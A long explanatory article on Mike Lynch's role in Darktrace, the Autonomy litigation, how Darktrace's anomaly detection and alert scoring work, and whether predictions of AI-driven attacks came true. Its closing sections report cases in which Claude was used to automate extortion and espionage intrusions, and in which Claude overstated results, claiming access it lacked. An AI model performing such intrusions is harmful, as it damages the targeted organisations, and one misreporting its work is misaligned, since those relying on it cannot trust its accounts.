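# Mike Lynch, Darktrace and the case for self-learning AI in cyber defence

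## What part did Mike Lynch play in creating Darktrace?

Mike Lynch (1965–2024) was a British technology entrepreneur who founded the software company Autonomy and later helped to create Darktrace, a cyber security company that started in Cambridge in 2013. Darktrace sells software that learns an organisation's normal activity and flags departures from it. It had more than 4,600 customers by the end of 2020, according to the *Registration Document* (2021) it filed before listing on the London Stock Exchange. Its leaders also warned that attackers would adopt AI, though many of the best-known warnings came from its executives rather than Lynch. How much of the company came from Lynch is disputed.

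Before going into business, Lynch did research at the University of Cambridge in signal processing and pattern recognition, which is roughly the mathematics of finding patterns in noisy data. His company Cambridge Neurodynamics built a program called the Dynamic Reasoning Engine. In Archives of IT's *Mike Lynch OBE Full Interview Transcript* (2017), Lynch recalled realising that the engine had much wider uses, because most of the world's information was text and computers of the time could do very little with it. Autonomy, which grew out of that program in 1996, sold software that searched emails, phone records and other unstructured material with Bayesian methods, which revise a probability as new evidence arrives. Hewlett-Packard bought Autonomy in 2011 for about $11 billion. A year later, Lynch and several former Autonomy colleagues set up Invoke Capital, an investment firm that aimed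 to build companies out of British science.

### The security problem

Lynch and Darktrace both contrasted the new product with perimeter defence, which uses tools such as firewalls and passwords to keep intruders out of an organisation's network. Perimeter defence does little about the insider threat, which is the harm done by people who already have access, such as an employee who steals files or a contractor who carelessly opens an infected attachment.

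The usual way to recognise an attack was signature-based detection, which matches activity to a stored description of a known attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. This works well on attacks already catalogued. New malware has no signature yet and can go undetected, a gap Darktrace set out to fill, as Ingenia's *Darktrace, an immune system for computers* explains.

Anomaly detection software builds a model of ordinary behaviour and flags activity that is improbable given what it has observed before. If an accountant's computer starts copying engineering drawings at three in the morning, the activity may match no known attack signature, but it is unusual for that computer. Darktrace's version uses unsupervised learning, a form of machine learning that finds patterns in data without examples labelled "attack" or "safe". Unusual activity is not necessarily hostile, and much of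 the later argument about the product concerns that difference.

### Lynch's account and the company's

Lynch gave his account in *Creating Darktrace*, a 2021 article in International Business Times UK that he wrote after the company's flotation. A couple of years before Darktrace existed, he was one of the few non-executive directors on the BBC's board with a technology background. Someone came to him because staff were looking up celebrities' salaries and leaking them to the press.

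Lynch compared the security of the day to a medieval castle, designed to hold off invaders. Better walls would not have helped, because the culprits were already inside. Organisations let employees and contractors in every morning, and Lynch wrote that some of these insiders were malevolent and "some just plain dumb". He thought the human immune system was a better model because it works within the body. AI could learn what was "self" on a company's network and so notice what was "other". Darktrace later sold the idea as the Enterprise Immune System.

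Lynch also describes how Darktrace was set up. Invoke had an incubator called DVL, which assembled a team and a technology before there was a company. Lynch staffed it partly with people he knew. Jack Stockdale took charge of the technology, and Poppy Gustafsson, later Darktrace's chief executive, joined DVL after working as an accountant at one of Lynch's earlier companies. Invoke spun Darktrace off in the spring of 2013. Invoke staff then handled daily operations while the developers worked on the software, and people from the British government joined once they had seen what the software could do. Invoke gradually withdrew, and by 2015, Lynch wrote, Darktrace "was plotting its own course".

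In the history section of its registration document, Darktrace traced its founding to a collaboration between cyber experts with government intelligence backgrounds and mathematicians who specialised in machine learning. It wrote that together they realised mathematics could protect against cyber threats. The passage does not mention Lynch. *Darktrace*, a timeline by Summit Partners, the company's largest institutional shareholder, lists a 2013 meeting between Cambridge mathematicians and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, just before the founding.

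Oddly, Invoke Capital gave much the same account on its own website. It described the mathematicians and intelligence experts as the founders, and said Invoke had provided the seed funding (a new company's first money) and been "instrumental in working with the founders". Gustafsson went further in April 2021, when Verdict quoted her calling Lynch "a visionary technologist" and "an early investor" with no part in the day-to-day running. But in the same year The Spectator introduced him to its listeners as one of Darktrace's founders.

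### Who deserves the credit

In 2021, both Lynch and Darktrace had reasons to slant their accounts of his role. Lynch was fighting extradition to the United States, and his article was partly an argument for Invoke's way of building companies. Darktrace was selling shares to the public, and its directors had listed its association with Lynch among the risks. Earlier statements and employment histories are better evidence of what he did.

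Some of these favour the company. Darktrace's launch announcement, *Invoke Capital makes first investment in fundamental cyber security technology* (2013), reads like a notice about an outside backer. Lynch speaks in it as an investor, and Steve Huxter, then Darktrace's managing director, says the company is pleased to have secured Invoke's support. Huxter, a former security adviser to the British government, told the magazine Information Age that he had already known about Cambridge work on recursive Bayesian estimation, a technique for updating an estimate continuously as data comes in. He had therefore learned of the idea independently of Lynch, and Information Age's *Darktrace applies Bayesian theory to cyber security* names him as a co-founder. David Palmer, who had worked at GCHQ and at the security service MI5, also joined at the founding, which fits poorly with Lynch's suggestion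 that the government people arrived once there was something to see.

Other facts favour Lynch. Stockdale, who has run Darktrace's technology from the start, was working for Lynch's firm, Invoke, in the year before Darktrace launched. According to Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews*, he was chief architect there from 2012 to 2013, and before that a technical director at Autonomy. In a 2016 description of itself, printed at the foot of Slaughter and May's *Luminance launches with backing of Invoke Capital*, Invoke said it had launched Darktrace and ran an in-house research division in Cambridge, which sounds very like DVL. Darktrace's own registration document identifies Invoke as its former controlling shareholder. Schwartz (2024), in *Darktrace—the cybersecurity firm with ties to deceased tech tycoon Mike Lynch*, found that half the board and six of the eight top executives had connections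 to Autonomy as of early 2020.

The term "seed funder" understates the role of Lynch's firm, which controlled Darktrace, lent it the money to operate and had employed its chief engineer. Lynch was a founder of the business in any ordinary sense of the word, but it is much harder to call him the inventor of its technology. Stockdale told Computer Weekly that the late Bill Fitzgerald, who headed Cambridge's signal processing laboratory, had taught a number of people the Bayesian inference that Darktrace uses. The former intelligence officers contributed knowledge of how attackers behave. Darktrace's own account came a little closer to this view of shared credit in *Directorate Change* (2024), the notice of Gustafsson's departure, which includes "business people" in the team alongside the mathematicians and the intelligence specialists.

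It is unclear who first had the immune-system idea. The evidence for the BBC episode is Lynch's own account, given eight years after the launch. The 2013 announcement starts from the premise that intruders are already in the network and that some of the risk may come from a company's own employees, so the insider problem was part of the pitch from the beginning. But it does not mention the BBC or credit the premise to Lynch. He and Huxter may have reached similar conclusions separately.

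### Money, posts and shares

Reports disagree on the size of Invoke's first investment in Darktrace. Global Venturing's *first trace of lynchs 1bn* reported that the terms were undisclosed and that Darktrace could expect between $10 million and $20 million. Information Age gave the same figures in pounds. City AM's *Lynch invests in cyber security* put the investment at £1 billion, which cannot be right. The newspaper seems to have confused it with Lynch's whole fund, which was $1 billion.

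The registration document has the best figures, and they are lower. Invoke paid £10,000 for its original shares. It then lent Darktrace £6.6 million (roughly $10 million at the time) between 2013 and 2015, without interest or security. Darktrace repaid the loans when institutional investors bought in during 2016 and 2017. The shares and loans were a cheap way to control a company that investors valued at $80 million by March 2015, according to The Register's *Ex-Autonomy chief Mike Lynch's Darktrace bags £12.6m from investors*.

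Lynch was never an executive or employee of Darktrace. *Company Overview for DARKTRACE HOLDINGS LIMITED (08562035)*, from Companies House, the official register of British companies, lists him as a director from 27 February 2015 to 30 November 2018, the month in which American prosecutors charged him over Autonomy. He also sat on Darktrace's Advisory Council from the company's founding until March 2021, when he moved to a Science & Technology Council that met a few times a year to advise executives on industry trends. He left that council in February 2023. He therefore held advisory seats after 2018, although Schwartz wrote that he had no formal position after that year.

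Invoke also stayed involved for longer than Lynch's article suggests. Darktrace's managers may have been making the daily decisions by 2015, as Lynch said, but the company paid Invoke's London company between $2.1 million and $3.0 million for management support in each of the three financial years to June 2020. The agreement was due to end only when Darktrace floated.

Lynch's shares also came through Invoke. In 2020 the Invoke company that held the Darktrace stake distributed it to its shareholders. By April 2021 Lynch held 5.13% of Darktrace and his wife, Angela Bacares, held 13.42%. Their combined stake had fallen to around 7% by April 2024, according to Schwartz.

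### Why the Autonomy case followed Darktrace

In November 2012 Hewlett-Packard announced that it was writing off $8.8 billion of what it had paid for Autonomy, and alleged that Autonomy's managers had inflated its revenues, which Lynch denied. In 2018 an American jury convicted Sushovan Hussain, Autonomy's former finance chief, of fraud. In January 2022 a High Court judge in London ruled that Hewlett-Packard had substantially succeeded in its civil fraud claim against Lynch and Hussain. A jury in San Francisco acquitted Lynch of every criminal charge in June 2024.

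The last two results are compatible because a civil judge decides which side's case is more likely true, while a criminal jury must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt to convict, and the two courts heard the evidence separately. The acquittal left the civil ruling in place. In July 2025 the judge held that Hussain and Lynch's estate owed Hewlett-Packard about £740 million, and interest later raised the total to about £930 million.

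This litigation affected Darktrace through its people and its funding, though none of it concerned the company's software. Hussain had sat on Darktrace's board from 2015 to 2016. Stephen Chamberlain, a former Autonomy finance executive whom the San Francisco jury acquitted along with Lynch, had worked at Darktrace since 2016. The US Department of Justice sent Darktrace subpoenas in 2018. Before the flotation, the directors warned investors of a possible money-laundering liability if Lynch and Hussain had funded Invoke with proceeds from the Autonomy sale, though they judged the risk of a successful prosecution low.

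None of the largest investment banks joined the group selling shares in Darktrace's IPO, and UBS reportedly resigned as a sponsor after its compliance department raised concerns, according to GlobalCapital's *Governance concerns won't derail Darktrace's IPO*. Darktrace still went ahead, pricing its shares at 250 pence on 30 April 2021. This valued the company at about £1.7 billion, according to LexisNexis' *Darktrace plc*, a little over half the £3 billion or so under discussion earlier that month.

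The comparison with Autonomy returned in January 2023, when Quintessential Capital Management, a New York short seller (a firm that profits when a share price falls), published a 70-page report accusing Darktrace of inflating its sales. The alleged methods included channel stuffing (booking more sales to resellers than real customers want) and round-tripping (disguising a company's own money as revenue when it comes back). Gustafsson rejected what she called "unfounded inferences", and Darktrace hired the accountants EY to review its books.

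EY finished its review in July 2023. It found a small number of errors and inconsistencies but nothing material to the financial statements, which Darktrace left unchanged. Quintessential asked for the full review, but Darktrace refused, saying it contained commercially sensitive information, so outsiders have had to rely on the company's summary. Nobody has proved wrongdoing. The allegations were about how Darktrace counted its sales and have no bearing on whether its software catches attackers.

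Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm, held takeover talks with Darktrace in 2022, but they ended without a deal. In April 2024 it offered about $5.3 billion for the company. Lynch died that August, and Thoma Bravo completed the purchase on 1 October, taking Darktrace off the London Stock Exchange.

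## How does the "enterprise immune system" work, and how well?

Darktrace's patents and marketing papers disclose a good deal about how the Enterprise Immune System works, but the company has disclosed much less about how often the system's alerts are right. The patents describe designs that Darktrace wanted to protect, and the software it shipped may differ from them in thresholds, weights or other respects.

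### From network traffic to an alert

In an invented example, a laptop's owner works in marketing in San Francisco from about 8.30 a.m. to 6 p.m., talks to the company's British office in the mornings and has no dealings in South-East Asia. *Anomaly Alert System For Cyber Threat Detection* (Dean and Stockdale, 2020), a Darktrace patent application that goes back to a British filing of February 2016, uses much the same employee as its example. One afternoon the laptop uploads several gigabytes to a server in Singapore that it has never contacted.

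The software receives a copy of the traffic passing through the network's switches and extracts metadata, such as which machines communicated, when, and how much data moved. Ingenia put the load at up to 100 million packets a second. Another Darktrace patent, *Cyber security using one or more models trained on a normal behavior* (2023), lists other possible sources, including log files, building swipe cards and the power consumption of individual machines.

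Next the software turns the metadata into numbers called features. Dean and Stockdale list 15 basic features to count for each device in each time interval, including data sent, connections to machines outside the network, requests to look up internet addresses, and failed logins. Nicole Eagan, then Darktrace's chief executive, told Helena Vieira of LSE Business Review in 2017 that the product analysed 400 features for every user and device. Many of these are presumably variations on the basic measures, since the patent application also allows for averages, logarithms and the outputs of other anomaly detectors.

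Darktrace's software uses the history of these numbers to learn a "pattern of life", the company's term for a model of how a user, device or network normally behaves. It fits a probability distribution to each device's past readings to estimate how rare a new reading is. According to *What cybersecurity can learn from biology* (Armstrong, 2015), a week of observation was enough to start. Rarity is harder to estimate for extreme readings. If the laptop has never sent more than 300 megabytes in an hour, its history doesn't directly show how rare three gigabytes would be. Dean and Stockdale therefore use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any on record.

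The software also compares devices with each other. Darktrace's white paper *Machine Learning* (2016) describes grouping devices that behave alike into clusters and using each cluster to help model the devices in it. If every laptop in marketing starts sending files to Singapore on the same afternoon, any one laptop's upload is less unusual.

The software updates its model by recursive Bayesian estimation, revising its estimate of a device's state whenever new data arrives. If the laptop kept uploading to Singapore every afternoon, the model would presumably start treating the uploads as normal. In the white paper, Darktrace names Bill Fitzgerald and Lynch as the two people who supervised its founding, but it did not give Lynch that credit in its 2021 history.

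Bayes' theorem also supplies the score. Let *p* be the chance that a device behaving normally would produce a reading more extreme than the one observed, and let *π* be the probability of anomalous behaviour before anyone looks at the reading. Dean and Stockdale then calculate:

probability of an anomaly = *π* / (*π* + (1 − *π*) × *p*)

The smaller *p* is, the closer the result comes to 1.

Suppose the laptop's owner works for a company with 10,000 devices, and the software takes one reading per device per hour, or 240,000 device-hours a day. If the security team will tolerate ten false alerts a day, Dean and Stockdale set *π* to 10 divided by 240,000, or one in 24,000. The laptop's upload volume, outside connections and address look-ups each reach a level it would exceed in only one normal hour out of 100,000. Each reading alone gives a probability of about 81%. With 15 measures in use,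 Dean and Stockdale's approximate threshold for an alert is 15/16, or about 94%, so none of the three readings would trigger one alone. Together they give more than 99% if they are independent, and the team gets an alert.

The measures are not fully independent, because a large upload tends to involve extra connections. Dean and Stockdale correct for this with a copula, a function that describes how the measures vary together.

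The starting probability behind that 99% came from the team's patience with false alerts, not from an estimate of how common attacks are, and the formula contains no model of what attackers do. The 99% is therefore not the chance that someone is attacking. The software then measures how far the result exceeds the threshold and converts that into a score from 0 to 100, which the team sees and uses to rank its alerts. Ingenia described Darktrace's percentage as how likely an activity is to be a genuine threat, but in the design that Dean and Stockdale set out, it means how unusual the activity is. A later Darktrace filing, Humphrey and Bazalgette's *Cyber Threat Defense System And Method*, comes closer to Ingenia's description because it feeds the scores of several models into a classifier that estimates the probability of a breach.

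Autonomous response, which Darktrace first sold as Antigena, restricts a device to its normal pattern of life when its activity passes a set level of severity. According to Ingenia, the software can interrupt particular connections, reconfigure part of the network or temporarily freeze a user's privileges. In principle, Antigena would cut the laptop's connection to Singapore and leave its link to the British office alone. Ingenia dates the launch to 2016, though some automated response was available earlier. David Palmer, Darktrace's director of technology, told Armstrong in 2015 that fewer than 1% of the organisations the company worked with had chosen to use it.

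One of Darktrace's own customer cases, *Every rule has an exception*, resembles the laptop example. In March 2017 a device opened remote-desktop connections to an outside machine that no other device on the network had contacted. Darktrace's software blocked all of the device's outgoing traffic for ten minutes, a much blunter response than cutting one suspicious connection. The device had first appeared on the network that day, so it can hardly have had a pattern of life of its own, and the alert must have been based mostly on what other devices did.

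### Self, other and merely unusual

In practice, the "self" that Lynch wanted AI to learn is a statistical summary of past behaviour, and "other" is any large departure from it. Neither label indicates a user's intent. The employee in San Francisco may be stealing files or sending a video to a newly hired agency in Singapore, and the two uploads could produce identical readings. A Darktrace interviewee accepted this point in Information Age, saying that people must supply the business context and decide how worrying a threat is.

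Hostile activity can also be routine. An intruder who is already active during the first week of learning becomes part of the baseline, and so does a salesperson who downloads the customer list every Monday and sells it. Other attackers may deliberately imitate normal behaviour. Darktrace asserts in *Cyber security using one or more models trained on a normal behavior* that a compromised machine will always behave measurably differently, however slightly. Even if that is true, the system has to pick out a slight difference among thousands of innocent ones.

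The comparison with the immune system is less favourable to Darktrace than its marketing suggests. Stacey and Bar-Yam (2013), who studied the immune system as a model for computer defence in *Principles of Security*, stress that it separates detection from action and regulates the link between them so that the response does not harm the body. When this regulation fails, the result is autoimmune disease. Armstrong described the digital equivalent, in which the software locks out the wrong person, or attackers make an important part of the network look suspicious so that the software shuts it down.

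Stacey and Bar-Yam also liken the signatures in a virus scanner to the templates that the immune system uses to recognise threats. The metaphor can therefore fairly describe signature-based detection too, which Darktrace dismisses in its white paper as a failing legacy approach. Darktrace's own design also includes some rules. The 2023 patent provides for hand-written conditions alongside the learned model, such as an alert when an employee facing disciplinary action opens sensitive information in an unusual way. Such conditions seem sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the white paper's claim that the approach "does not depend on rules or signatures".

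### Was Darktrace first?

The idea of self-learning cyber defence is decades older than Darktrace, though in the same white paper the company called its product "the world's first truly self-learning cyber defense solution". In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model that built statistical profiles of users' normal behaviour and treated departures from them as possible intrusions. In 2000 Axelsson wrote in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the early anomaly detection systems "were all self-learning".

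The immune analogy is nearly as old. In 1994 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues published a method for telling self from non-self in a computer. They generated detectors at random, threw away any that matched the data they wanted to protect, and used the rest to watch for changes. The body similarly weeds out immune cells that react to its own tissue. In 1996 Forrest and other colleagues published a paper on a "sense of self" for Unix programs, a phrase Eagan also used to explain Darktrace in 2017.

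Darktrace has a better claim to commercial success with the idea than to a scientific advance. The Information Age interviewee counted more than 1,500 deployments in little over three years, and Darktrace may have been the first company to sell unsupervised detection on that scale.

### The base-rate problem

Better engineering can reduce false alarms in anomaly detection but not eliminate them. The base rate, meaning the share of observed activity that is malicious, is tiny. Even a detector that rarely flags harmless activity will raise many false alarms, because there is so much harmless activity.

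Suppose that five of the invented company's 240,000 daily device-hours are malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of those and raises a false positive, an alert about harmless activity, in 0.1% of the others. On an average day it would produce 4.5 true alerts and about 240 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be true. Catching all five malicious hours would raise that share only to about 2%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001% instead would leave between two and three false alerts a day, and about 65% of alerts would be true.

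Axelsson made this argument with a small site that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and paper mills to suggest that people would be extremely sceptical of a detector even if only half its alarms were false.

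Darktrace's design partly addresses this problem by letting the security team choose how many false alerts it will tolerate, so the team should not face 240 a day unless it wants to. But if the team sees only the ten strangest device-hours each day, it will miss an intrusion that ranks fiftieth. Ranking alerts therefore lets a customer choose between false alerts and missed attacks, which is more accurate than the claim in Darktrace's white paper that ranking removes the problem of numerous false positives.

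### Combining weak signals

The security industry's main reply is that nobody should judge a device on one odd reading. Darktrace concedes in *Resurgence of the Feodo banking trojan on a government network*, another of its own customer cases, that each anomaly could have been a false positive, but together they pointed to a widespread infection.

The arithmetic strongly supports this reply. Suppose the invented company runs two detectors, each with the same 90% catch rate and 0.1% false-positive rate as before, and raises an alert only when both fire. If their errors are independent, both will fire on a harmless hour about once in a million. The company would then get about four true alerts a day and one false alert roughly every four days, so about 94% of its alerts would be real.

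This calculation assumes that the two detectors are independent. But a new backup service, like a thief, produces a large upload and an unfamiliar destination at the same moment, so it can set off both. If the second detector fires on one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the company gets 24 false alerts a day and only about 14% of its alerts are real, which is still much better than 2%. The software can use a copula to avoid counting the same evidence twice, but that doesn't help it distinguish the backup from the theft.

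Axelsson's calculation also assumed that an attack shows up in a single event, though Axelsson conceded that this assumption fits anomaly detection less well. The software has many chances to detect an intruder who spends days inside a network, and the security team needs it to succeed only once.

The other half of the reply is automated triage, in which Darktrace's Cyber AI Analyst investigates alerts and writes summaries of incidents. According to Darktrace's own case study, it did this during an attack on an airport's systems. If it cut the time staff spend on each alert from 20 minutes to two, handling 240 alerts a day would take eight hours of work instead of 80. But once the software also dismisses alerts, it becomes another detector, with its own error rate.

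### What tests have found

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why organisations used so few of the many machine-learning intrusion detectors that researchers had published. They pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the variety of normal traffic, the gap between finding an anomaly and explaining what it means, and the difficulty of running a sound test. Many organisations have since bought Darktrace's system, but these four problems still apply.

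*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) presents an open-source detector that caught every malicious flow (an exchange of data between two machines) in a recording of traffic from one 2011 botnet, and 99.7% of its alerts were correct. The result is weak evidence about software that learns each network from scratch, because the developer trained this detector beforehand. The share of correct alerts would also fall on a network where attacks were rarer.

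A comparison in the same paper shows that a tool's measured performance depends heavily on what the tester counts. Zeek, an established network monitor, missed 97.8% of the malicious flows, but every alert it raised identified the right machine, which might be enough for a team looking for infected computers.

*Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of defences for the systems that run plants and machinery, found that combining signatures with anomaly detection consistently gave higher detection rates and fewer false positives than using either alone. This supports using a product like Darktrace's alongside older tools, and counts against the white paper's suggestion that many of those tools face extinction.

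At least two outside organisations have tested Darktrace itself. The Technology Advancement Center, an American facility set up in partnership with US Cyber Command, ran five exploits against the version for federal agencies during a two-month evaluation. Darktrace announced that the software had detected 100% of anomalous behaviours. The center wrote its own criteria and test plan, which counts in the evaluation's favour, but five exploits are very few. A detector that misses a third of all attacks would still catch five in a row about 13% of the time. The announcement also gives no false-positive figure, and without one a perfect detection score means little, because software that flagged everything would get the same score. Darktrace calls the evaluation an "independent government assessment" on its download page, although its announcement describes the center as "non-government-operated".

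A competitor, Awake Security, commissioned the other test, in which the laboratory Tolly compared its product with Darktrace's. Awake also supplied the five scenarios. Tolly's *Evaluating the Evolution of Network Traffic Analysis* reported that Awake detected significantly more threats, but its published abstract gives no figures for Darktrace. The test ran on the live network of a Darktrace customer that was already considering Awake as a replacement, according to Help Net Security's *Product showcase*. The scenarios used stolen credentials, ordinary administration tools and popular cloud services rather than malware. Learning normal behaviour should in theory expose such attacks, so the result is a reason to doubt Darktrace's approach, though it is not a reliable measurement of how well the product works.

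Customers' opinions fill some of the gap, but poorly. PeerSpot (2026), which collects user reviews, credits Darktrace with "minimal false positives" but also says, in the same short summary, that users want fewer false positives.

Fair tests are hard to build. For *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2022), researchers had to make harmless and hostile machines indistinguishable except by their traffic, so that detectors could not pick out the attackers by an irrelevant clue. But testers can measure both missed attacks and false alarms. For *Enterprise Advanced Security NDR Detection* (2025), SE Labs mixed legitimate files with targeted attacks and rated a VMware network detector 94% for detection and 98% for its handling of legitimate material.

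## What did Lynch and Darktrace warn about AI attackers, and were they right?

Darktrace's executives predicted for years that attackers would adopt AI, and they were right. They were less reliable about the timing, and attackers have mostly used a different kind of AI from the one they described. Lynch and some of the executives also said AI attacks were already happening when there was little public evidence of any.

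### The warnings from 2016 to 2021

In a July 2016 funding announcement, Darktrace listed "machine-based attacks" among the threats its software could identify. The phrase is too vague to count as a warning about AI, because it could also describe worms, which have spread between computers by themselves since the 1980s. In May 2017, Eagan told LSE Business Review that cyber security had become an arms race, which is also rather general.

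Lynch spoke about AI several times in 2017, mostly as an enthusiast. When Archives of IT asked him that January whether he saw any catastrophe ahead, he joked that the scenarios could fill four hours. He explained one political scenario, saying that technology was changing much faster than human emotions or institutions such as the nation state, and that he doubted politicians could keep up.

In November 2017 Lynch spoke at a Royal Society debate, recorded in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The impact on society of machine learning* (2017). He thought the world had much more to fear from evil people than from machines, and he worried that people who did not understand machine learning would regulate it badly. The first point fits Darktrace's later warnings about human criminals using AI as a tool. But John Neilson, who wrote the record, noted at the end that the discussion had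 not covered what AI meant for security.

Lynch came closer to Darktrace's argument when he talked about finance. According to Tromans in *LUMINANCE BACKER MIKE LYNCH*, Lynch told a parliamentary group on AI that AI might have to regulate financial markets, because AI would also be trading in them and nothing else could keep up.

Palmer, Darktrace's director of technology, made a much more specific prediction in written evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI. He warned that attackers could use AI to imitate people's writing styles and make phishing more convincing. Phishing means sending fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. He added that hackers who knew nothing about AI could learn enough within months to cause havoc. Hackett's *Darktrace CEO* (2019) dates this evidence to 2018, but Palmer may have written it earlier, because the committee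 was already holding hearings in 2017 (UK Parliament, *What are the dangers of artificial intelligence*, 2017). At a London conference in 2018, he said he worried most about AI-led spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person (teiss, *AI-led spear phishing worries me the most*).

The best-known phrase came from Eagan, who told Hackett in March 2019 that security would become "a full-on war of algorithms". She expected attackers to use AI and said there had already been "early glimpses" of it. That year Emily Orton, a co-founder of Darktrace, told The Irish Times that "AI versus AI" lay in the future, but said criminals' growing use of AI was one reason organisations were buying products like Darktrace's.

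In 2020 Darktrace published *AI-Augmented Attacks and the Battle of the Algorithms*, its most detailed forecast. The paper describes an imaginary gang of about 15 people who want to steal weapons designs from an arms manufacturer. It goes through the attack twice, first with ordinary methods and then with AI helping at every stage. Darktrace called the AI version a thought experiment and conceded it had not yet seen "conclusive evidence" of such attacks. It thought attackers were probably using AI for some individual tasks, and that AI-driven attacks were "not years away".

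Lynch made a stronger claim a year later. In his 2021 article for International Business Times UK, he wrote that most people knew that "AI-based cyber-attacks occur every day". He added that AI now commonly detected and repelled them. He gave no example of such an attack and cited no source.

### AI-written phishing

Palmer's prediction about phishing has proved the most accurate. General-purpose language models can imitate a person's style from a few samples. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to several governments had used such models for tasks that included drafting phishing material. Palmer had given his evidence about six years earlier, but he had not said when his prediction would come true.

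He was also right that attackers would not need to understand AI, and if anything he overestimated how much work they would have to do. In 2018, a criminal who wanted software to imitate a company's finance director would probably have had to find a suitable model and train it on the director's emails. A few years later, they could ask a chatbot to do it.

The prediction was modest, however, because researchers had already shown that the basic idea worked. Darktrace's 2020 paper builds its phishing stage around an existing program that wrote targeted tweets. Palmer still deserves credit for identifying a real danger and describing it precisely enough that others could later check it.

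### Malware that adapts

In the 2020 scenario, the gang's malware learns the normal pattern of life on an infected computer, then imitates it to hide. The malware would be using a method close to Darktrace's own against the defender.

In the nearest case on record, Ukraine's computer emergency response team found Russian malware in July 2025 that used a language model to write commands during the attack, according to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security. The commands gathered information about the infected system and stole data. The malware could therefore vary what it did without its developers writing every command in advance, which is a kind of adaptation. But it relied on a model trained on general text, whereas the malware Darktrace imagined learned from the machine it had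 infected.

Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, gave a similar date for the change. He told the Infosecurity Europe conference that attackers were using language models as chatbots in early 2025 and started building them into their attacks in mid-2025, as Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe 2026* (2026) reported. In 2020, Darktrace had expected adaptive malware in "the near future", so it was about five years early.

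### Attacks run largely by AI

In 2016, before most of these warnings, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a public contest between AI hackers, the Cyber Grand Challenge, at a hacking convention in Las Vegas. For ten hours, automated systems competed for a $2 million prize by looking for flaws in each other's software while protecting their own. The contest showed that machines could attack and defend without human help, but only on a network set up for the purpose. The winning system, Mayhem, then entered the human version of the competition and "got trounced", according to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*.

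The contest was good evidence that Eagan's war of algorithms was possible, but rather weak evidence that it would happen soon. In Darktrace's 2020 paper, an imaginary gang finds a way in with a program based on software from Shellphish, one of the teams that competed. In 2023, when Schneier published a book on the subject, Harvard Magazine still described autonomous AI hackers as science fiction. Schneier called the idea "not stupid science fiction", because the main components already existed.

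In October 2025, Schneier, Adkins and Evron wrote that AI agents "are now hacking computers", at a level well beyond the 2016 contest. Two months earlier Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had reported stopping a criminal who used Claude to automate an entire extortion campaign. Claude broke into networks, collected passwords, chose which data to steal, worked out how much to demand and wrote the threatening emails. Another criminal used Claude to create and market ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

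Anthropic then reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls the campaign the first publicly documented case in which a state-backed group used a leading AI model to run most of an intrusion. People chose the objectives and set rough limits. Claude did most of the exploring of networks, exploiting of weaknesses and collecting of data, largely with familiar open-source tools.

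Darktrace's 2020 paper, a thought experiment written five years earlier, matches this division of labour well. Its imaginary hackers mostly supervise, leaving "the heavy lifting to the machines", and they rely on tools that anyone can download.

The paper's figures are much less convincing. Darktrace supposed that the gang could manage at most two operations at a time without AI and up to 200 with it. The paper gives no basis for the figure of 200. Going from two operations to 200 would cut the gang's fifteen people from 7.5 per operation to 0.075. If operations took as long as before, AI would have to remove 99% of the human work on each.

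The espionage campaign fell short of that in at least one respect, because Claude regularly overstated its results, claiming access it did not have or presenting public information as a discovery. People had to check whether stolen passwords worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign down. Darktrace had assumed that AI would bring "even better results" and did not consider that it might mislead the attackers.

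The paper also predicted that AI would make attackers harder to identify, because it would remove the human elements of an attack. In this case AI may have made the spies easier to identify. They depended on a commercial model, so its maker could see their requests and eventually exposed them. Attackers who run a model on their own computers would not have that problem.

Much of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic is the original source for the extortion and espionage cases, and Irregular sells security testing to AI developers. But Anthropic was reporting the misuse of its own product, including its failures. The Ukrainian discovery and Mandiant's investigations also point to the same change in the same year.

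### Were AI attacks already happening?

The claims that attackers were already using AI were the weakest. Hackett's article gives no example of Eagan's early glimpses, and The Irish Times gives none of Orton's AI-using criminals. A year after both interviews, Darktrace itself wrote that it had no conclusive evidence of this. Lynch's article does not explain how what was only suspected in 2020 had become a daily event by 2021.

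Lynch may have been using "AI-based" loosely. Darktrace's paper includes programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software, in an attacker's AI toolkit. If an attack counts as AI-based when any part of it uses machine learning, Lynch was quite possibly right. But then his statement was hardly alarming, and it had little to do with whether defenders needed AI to repel the attack.

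It is also hard to prove that such attacks were not happening in 2021, when investigators had fewer ways to identify them. The recipient of a phishing email usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. Investigators learned of the 2025 cases by examining the malware or because the model's maker could see how criminals were using it.

Lynch had the same difficulty, though, and he wrote as if the matter were settled. His sentence describes 2026 much better than the year he wrote it. People whose job was to watch attackers became convinced much later than he did. McKenzie put the "step change" at around October 2025, when he and his colleagues went from sceptical about AI to embracing it.

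### Mythos and the British response

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos, a new model that was very good at finding flaws in software, was too dangerous to release. On 14 April a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that there was "a huge element of hype" in this, and that AI companies "cry wolf all the time". The witness pointed out that OpenAI had said something similar about an early GPT model in February 2019.

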